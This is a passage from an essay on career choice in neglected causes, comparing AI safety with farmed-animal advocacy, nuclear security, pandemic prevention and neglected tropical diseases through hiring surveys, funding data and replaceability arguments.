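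Replaceability applies to quitting as well. Anthropic can hire another pretraining researcher, so losing Coxon's work may hardly slow it down. His warning was much harder to replace. Mint says his post had more than 125 million views, and people probably paid attention partly because he had worked at both companies.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits* reports that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. His reply shows that at least some staff can discuss the danger openly, though criticising their employer's decisions might be harder. Unlike Hubinger, Coxon was making models more capable, which 80,000 Hours already advises most people not to do, so his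 resignation is weak evidence about whether safety staff should leave too.

### What evidence would change people's minds

Supporters of safety work inside companies would have a stronger case if they could name dangerous releases or training runs that safety staff had stopped. They would also need evidence that the company would otherwise have gone ahead, since it might have stopped for commercial reasons. Supporters should become less confident if most people who left safety teams said, once free to speak, that managers had ignored their findings. Outsiders could also check whether companies give their safety teams the computing power they promised.

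To test whether safety work speeds up AI, researchers could trace how companies use that work. If a company uses a new technique mainly to sell more, and competitors quickly copy it, the critics are probably right about that technique. A method that catches dangerous behaviour without making the model more useful should be less worrying. Researchers could also follow people who took safety jobs and the runners-up for those jobs, and see what each was working on two years later. That would show how often safety staff move to other work and what they would probably have done if they hadn't got the job.

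None of this evidence would persuade someone who agrees with Williams about George and thinks the same of AI companies. They might accept that a safety researcher reduces the risk and still refuse to work for a company that creates it.

If our graduate would consider the job, she should ask what the team has published, whether the company has acted on it, and whether she could criticise the company after leaving. She could write down now what would make her resign and give the list to a friend who works elsewhere. 80,000 Hours also advises people to make sure they can afford to quit. Coxon left after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

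## How the argument fares in other neglected causes

Recruiters for AI safety and for other causes tell people that few others are doing the work. Campaigners for farmed animals, nuclear security experts, and people who try to prevent pandemics or treat neglected tropical diseases can all call their causes neglected. If the small-field argument is sound, it should hold for any large problem that few people work on. But one more person adds far more in some of these fields than in others, because different things hold the work back.

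### Farmed-animal advocacy

Farmed-animal advocacy is about as neglected as AI safety by headcount. Driscoll (2025) surveyed 211 organisations in 50 countries for *State of the Movement 2024*. In their latest financial year, these organisations had spent $259.6 million on helping animals farmed or caught for food. Driscoll gives staff numbers only in bands, such as five to nine. If every organisation were at the bottom of its band, they would employ about 2,300 people in total. The true number of farmed-animal advocates could be lower because some of these people work on pets or other causes, or higher because some organisations didn't take part.

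Farm-animal organisations spent 85% of their money in North America and Europe, while about 80% of farmed vertebrates live in Asia, according to *The AI Windfall* (Bollard, 2026), an issue of Coefficient Giving's newsletter on farm animals. They also spent over six times as much on land animals as on aquatic ones. Someone who campaigns for farmed fish in Indonesia therefore probably has far fewer colleagues than someone who campaigns for hens in Britain, although a headcount of the field would include both. But the campaigner in Indonesia also needs to know the local language, industry and officials.

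Animal Advocacy Careers has listed a fairly steady 600–700 charity jobs a year on its job board since 2021, although it expected the number to grow as donors gave more. It thinks one reason is that most organisations are short of money, especially since the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder had been a major donor. Another is that many countries lack the official egg standards that campaigns against cages rely on. An extra campaigner can't achieve much there until someone writes those standards.

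Animal Advocacy Careers has surveyed the animal advocacy movement about its skill shortages four times since 2020. For its *Effective animal advocacy bottlenecks surveys*, published in January 2021, it contacted 56 organisations, and 39 replied. They named lack of money as a key limit on their work, followed closely by lack of qualified applicants. The hardest people to hire were senior leaders, fundraisers, and specialists in policy, lobbying or law. Three years later, leaders who answered the survey for Rethink Priorities' *2024 Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum* expected a growing need for much the same skills, along with campaigning and knowledge of populous countries that the movement has neglected.

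Employers were less short of good applicants in general. In the survey for Rethink Priorities' *Animal Advocacy Strategy Forum 2023 Summary*, 21 of 35 leaders felt they could hire some or many outstanding candidates if they chose, while 23 said cost always or often limited their hiring. Most of these employers would have benefited more from money for salaries than from another good applicant.

In the 2021 surveys, Animal Advocacy Careers also asked researchers, grantmakers and other supporters of the movement about a good but not outstanding candidate for charity jobs. How much would that person have to donate each year to do as much good by earning to give? The average answer was $28,200, though answers ranged from $100 to $90,000. Our graduate could donate $50,000, so by the average answer she should take the software job unless she would be an outstanding candidate. At the salaries organisations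 reported then, her donation would pay for nearly one employee in a rich country or about five in a poorer one.

But when surveyed about someone who had spent ten years becoming an excellent candidate, employers generally preferred an application from that person to a donation worth half the salary. The two answers are compatible because the second candidate would be much harder to replace.

### The charge of "scarcity-baiting"

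Animal Advocacy Careers has recruited people with much the same argument as AI safety recruiters. It told readers that animal organisations had a small pool of candidates, and that recruiting more people could be highly valuable even after accounting for what would have happened otherwise. In the July 2025 dispute about whether effective altruism still lacked talent, Siobhan Ball cited one of Animal Advocacy Careers' LinkedIn posts as an example of "scarcity-baiting". She knew two other people looking for work in the cause who had at least one of the skills in the post, and all three had already worked for effective altruist organisations.

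Animal Advocacy Careers replied in the comments on Ball's post that organisations can struggle to find the right people while talented people struggle to find jobs. It had listed 3,000 jobs from 2021 to 2024 and counted about 380 as high-impact. Employers had re-advertised 18% of those, compared with 2.5% of the rest.

These figures are better evidence than a survey, because re-advertising a job takes an employer time. But they don't show a general shortage. Employers re-advertised about 134 of the 3,000 jobs, about 68 of them high-impact, and they advertised more than four fifths of the high-impact jobs only once. Animal Advocacy Careers also defined high-impact jobs partly by whether they needed skills it already knew to be scarce, so you would expect employers to re-advertise those jobs more often, and the higher rate doesn't show that higher-impact jobs are harder to fill. Some employers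 may also have re-advertised because their first hire left or because they had changed their minds about the job.

Animal Advocacy Careers added that a large number of applicants doesn't mean that many are suitable. A candidate may need the right seniority, skills, outlook and cultural fit, permission to work in the country, and a willingness to accept the salary. If 40% of applicants met each of these six requirements, and the requirements were independent, about one in 244 would meet them all. An employer with 300 applicants would then find about one suitable person on average. Employers can change the salary, though, and Bollard thinks salaries in the movement are mostly too low. When he left law school, he chose an animal welfare job at $42,000 a year over a law firm's offer of $160,000, and few experienced managers would do the same.

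Animal Advocacy Careers accepted that employers hadn't yet hired some great candidates, and Ball replied that talk of gaps would make more sense once they had. Animal Advocacy Careers later conceded that the movement had gained a lot of talent in the last few years and didn't have enough high-impact jobs for everyone. It had therefore begun to promote earning to give, other kinds of donating and policy work as well as charity jobs. The LinkedIn post had apparently named the scarce skills, but a recruiting message also has to give the number of jobs to be accurate, because someone can have one of those skills and still lack the seniority or live in the wrong country.

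By late 2025, Animal Advocacy Careers thought that only about 50 of the roughly 700 jobs advertised each year gave one person a very large influence. For many of the others, it thought the best two applicants would do about equally well. It now suggests that more people take jobs in food companies, governments and the media. An advocate who becomes a supermarket's egg buyer probably replaces someone who wouldn't have cared much about hens, and the supermarket pays her salary. One group in South-East Asia told Animal Advocacy Careers that a single employee had persuaded a well-known retailer to stop selling eggs from caged hens, which the group doubted would have happened otherwise.

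This is MacAskill's argument for earning to give, applied to influence instead of donations. Its weakness is that a new buyer may have no say over which eggs the supermarket sells. Animal Advocacy Careers acknowledges that the potential of these jobs is largely unknown and doesn't recommend them to anyone who wants a safe bet.

Its evidence about its own services is also uncertain. By 2024 it had filled 105 jobs in five years and spent $950,000, and it cautiously valued the additional good from its placements and the donations it had prompted at $2.5 million. It now considers its randomised trials a mistake. The results led it to pause its advice calls for a year, because it believed its online course was equally promising and cheaper. It later concluded that the calls had been a major influence on seven careers and the course on five, and that the calls were among its most cost-effective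 services. But these counts depend on its own judgement of what influenced people. The trials may have misled it mainly because they were too small to justify a firm conclusion.

### What new money would change

Animal charities may soon have much more to spend. Kankyoku (2026) put the movement's worldwide spending at about $300 million a year and thought the movement might no longer be short of money, because staff at AI companies could become very rich when those companies go public. By August 2026, according to Bollard, people who had made fortunes in AI had already given tens of millions of dollars that year to help farmed animals. He expects talent, strategy and discipline to replace money as the movement's main limits. If he is right, each extra dollar will achieve less, so matching a good candidate's work will take more than the $28,200 it once did.

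The EA Animal Welfare Fund's *The animal welfare movement could scale fast* asks charities to plan how they would double their spending without losing much impact per dollar. It suggests contracting professionals from outside the movement, even if they care less about animals, and spending more on advertising, equipment and legal work as well as staff. Todd doubted that AI safety donors could rely on uncommitted researchers, whose work is hard to judge. Money can replace commitment more easily in animal campaigns, because a campaign director can tell whether a lawyer has filed a case or a supermarket has signed a pledge.

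Managers in animal advocacy are harder to replace. Sofia Balderson, who runs Hive, a network for animal advocates, argues in *The management capacity gap in animal advocacy* that a shortage of managers may soon limit the movement's growth. She estimates that managing one person well takes two to four hours a week, so managing a team of five takes 10–20 hours. Many managers also run campaigns and raise money. Balderson expects AI to make the shortage worse by taking over junior work, since most of the movement's managers started in junior jobs. But she thinks AI could also save managers time and help people from other industries learn about the movement faster.

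AI safety isn't the only field with a shortage of people who can lead others. The same shortage probably arises in any young field where funding and the number of junior applicants grow faster than the number of experienced staff.

### Nuclear security

Nuclear security became more neglected when the MacArthur Foundation, a large American philanthropy, stopped funding it. The foundation announced the decision in 2021, after more than 40 years of funding the field. By its own estimate, it had provided about 45% of philanthropic funding for independent groups working on nuclear risks. MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges* reports that the foundation gave $100 million from 2015 to 2020, or about $17 million a year. If that was 45% of the total, all donors gave around $37 million a year, about a seventh of what Driscoll's animal organisations spent.

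MacArthur gave a final $30 million over the next three years. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, expected a gap of about $5 million a year after that, even counting new donors. At $100,000 per post, $5 million a year would employ 50 people. Nobody seems to have published a count of the jobs actually lost, but Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* reported in 2024 that, according to grantees, nuclear security was struggling the most of the fields MacArthur was leaving.

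Suppose 350 people worked for these groups and 50 lost their jobs. Under the logarithmic rule, one more person would now add 17% more than before, because the field is smaller. But if our graduate wins one of the remaining posts, she displaces one of the 50 experienced people looking for work, and if nobody pays her, she may add nothing. A donor who restores a post puts an expert back to work without displacing anyone. The rule goes wrong here because the field has lost the money to pay for useful work, so its smaller size doesn't give a newcomer more opportunity to do that work.

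Small donors can't easily fix this. The graduate's $50,000 would pay half a salary for a year, which nobody can plan a career around. Krepon, in *Time for a Big Philanthropic Bet*, wrote that people like him couldn't have made arms control their profession without help from foundations such as MacArthur. Toma argues that large commitments over several years, unlike small, restricted grants, also let groups try new approaches.

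A field's size is a better guide if you know why people left it. In *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*, the MacArthur Foundation explains that it saw no clear way to reach its strategy's ambitious goals in the time it had set. That strategy aimed to reduce the world's reliance on highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear weapons. The outside evaluation behind its decision to leave hadn't tried to assess the whole field. MacArthur's exit is therefore some evidence against that strategy, but weak evidence that nuclear risk in general is intractable.

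Progress in this field is also irregular and depends on politicians. MacArthur had earlier supported work that contributed to the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States helped former Soviet states secure and dismantle their weapons. The American withdrawal from the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 hindered its later strategy. An expert may work for ten years without visible results before helping to write an important treaty, so a donor who judges her after nine years would think she had failed. Another year without a nuclear war is also weak evidence of whether the experts made a difference, since they might have prevented a war or there might have been none to prevent.

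Someone who already has access to decision-making could still add a lot. A civil servant who moves to an arms-control team doesn't need a foundation to pay her, and she may be involved when governments are ready to negotiate.

### Pandemic prevention

Pandemic prevention looks either well funded or badly neglected, depending on what you count. In 2022 the World Health Organization and the World Bank estimated that preparing properly for pandemics would cost about $31 billion a year, including $10.5 billion in new international funding. This money would cover ordinary public health work such as laboratories and disease surveillance, which employs a great many people. Far fewer specialise in the worst cases, such as a virus engineered to kill as many people as possible. The office that supports the international treaty against biological weapons has had only three or four staff.

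Another applicant for that office wouldn't make it larger, because governments decide how many people it employs. Governments can also undo far more work than one newcomer could do. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled 22 projects to develop mRNA vaccines, together worth nearly $500 million. An adviser who could have saved even one of those projects might have contributed more than another scientist working on them.

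Better tools matter too, and the value of improving one depends on the others. Suppose stopping an outbreak requires people to detect it in time, a government to act, and good enough masks, tests or vaccines to be available. If the chances of these are 90%, 50% and 40%, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 18%. Raising the chance of detection by ten percentage points increases that to 20%, while raising the chance of good equipment by the same amount increases it to 22.5%. The engineer who improves the equipment therefore adds more than twice as much to the chance of success as the scientist who improves detection, even if equally few people work on each.

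Many of the useful jobs in reducing catastrophic biological risk are probably in governments, universities and companies. One reader of Animal Advocacy Careers' five-year review commented that this field has even fewer organisations of its own than animal advocacy, but many opportunities elsewhere. Looking only at specialist charities would therefore exaggerate how neglected the problem is and leave out much of the work.

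Results are easier to observe in biosecurity than in nuclear security. Ordinary outbreaks show how quickly a country detects a disease, and engineers can measure how well a mask filters air. But nobody can safely test a country's defences against an engineered pandemic, so the evidence is weakest for the cases that matter most to people who work on existential risk.

### Neglected tropical diseases

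Neglected tropical diseases are infections such as river blindness, trachoma and intestinal worms that mainly affect poor people in hot countries. Over a billion people need treatment for at least one of them each year. Several of these diseases are treated with cheap pills, and drug companies donate much of the supply. Local health workers, volunteers and teachers give out the pills, so the number of specialists is a poor measure of how much treatment the field can deliver.

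Suppose our graduate could run a programme that treats a million children a year, and that treating one more child costs $1. If she earned to give instead, her $50,000 would pay to treat 50,000 more children. Taking the job would do as much good only if she could treat 50,000 more children than the runner-up with the same budget. That is 5% of the programme, which a very good manager might achieve. But if the runner-up would be almost as good, donating would do more good. The case for donating would be stronger still if local staff did most of the work and the programme had many experienced applicants.

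This holds only if the programme can use the money to reach more people. As Todd pointed out, effective altruists often picked charities that could, so those charities aren't typical. Dengue and Chagas disease have no cheap pill suitable for a whole population, and a scientist who develops a better treatment or test could add far more than a donor who pays for existing ones. When a disease has nearly disappeared, a programme may also need someone who can find the last cases from incomplete data, similar to our graduate's work for the lead charity.

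In 2025 the United States shut down most of its roughly $115-million-a-year programme against these diseases. As in nuclear security, the cut made the cause more neglected without creating jobs for newcomers. But here a small donor can replace part of the loss straight away, because $1,000 still pays for treatments even if nobody promises another $1,000 next year.

Health programmes can count the people they treat and test whether infections have fallen. Researchers still disagree about how much some of the treatments, especially mass deworming, improve children's health and later earnings. Even so, a donor to these programmes can learn more about what her money achieved in a year than a donor to nuclear security or AI safety usually can.

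### Which parts of the argument are general

The table compares the four causes with AI safety. The sizes aren't directly comparable because no one has counted people and money the same way for all five.

| Cause | Size | Main limit | Feedback on results | What a newcomer adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI safety | 1,100 people counted in 2025; perhaps a few thousand | Supervisors and experienced leaders | Good for known failures with tests, poor for catastrophic risk | Much if she can lead or judge research; often little as another junior applicant |
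| Farmed-animal advocacy | Perhaps 2,300 people or more; about $260 million a year | Money until recently; increasingly managers and policy specialists | Good on pledges and laws, weaker on how animals' lives change | Much in a few hard-to-fill jobs; otherwise often less than a good donor |
| Nuclear security | Perhaps $37 million a year from donors before MacArthur left | Funded posts and political access | Poor | Little without a salary; more with access to government |
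| Pandemic prevention | Billions of dollars for general preparedness; few specialists in the worst cases | Political decisions and better tools | Fair for natural outbreaks, poor for engineered ones | Depends on her access or technical skill |
| Neglected tropical diseases | Over a billion people to treat each year; few specialists per patient | Money for delivery; tools for some diseases | Good on treatment and infection, disputed on long-term benefits | Often less than a donation, except in specialist work |

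In all five causes, people can expect to find better opportunities where fewer others have looked, but they can use those opportunities only if they also have whatever else the work needs, such as a salary, a supervisor, a minister who will listen or a drug that works. An extra person therefore adds most when the work has everything it needs except people like her. This is why advice to "join a neglected field" could be good for an experienced lobbyist in animal advocacy and bad for a graduate in nuclear security.

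Results are also hard to measure in several causes, but this can have opposite effects. Todd thought it would leave AI safety with more money than trustworthy people to fund. In nuclear security, a major donor left because it couldn't see its grants leading to its goals. So such a field may be short of either committed people or money, depending on how patient its donors are.

The astronomical stakes don't apply to deworming, and they apply to farmed animals only if today's campaigns affect how people treat animals far into the future. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics could threaten humanity's future, so people recruiting for work on these risks can use the same arithmetic as AI safety recruiters, which is open to the same doubts. Useful research on these risks may also increase the danger, as in AI safety, since a method for studying a deadly virus could help someone make one.

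AI safety differs from other neglected causes mostly in how quickly its needs may change. AI agents can already do some of its research, and how much more they can soon do depends on progress in AI itself. The work may also have a deadline. If companies build AGI by 2030, someone who needs eight years to become a good research manager will be too late to help beforehand. An animal campaigner could spend the same eight years learning to manage campaigns well, and there would probably still be billions of animals in factory farms.
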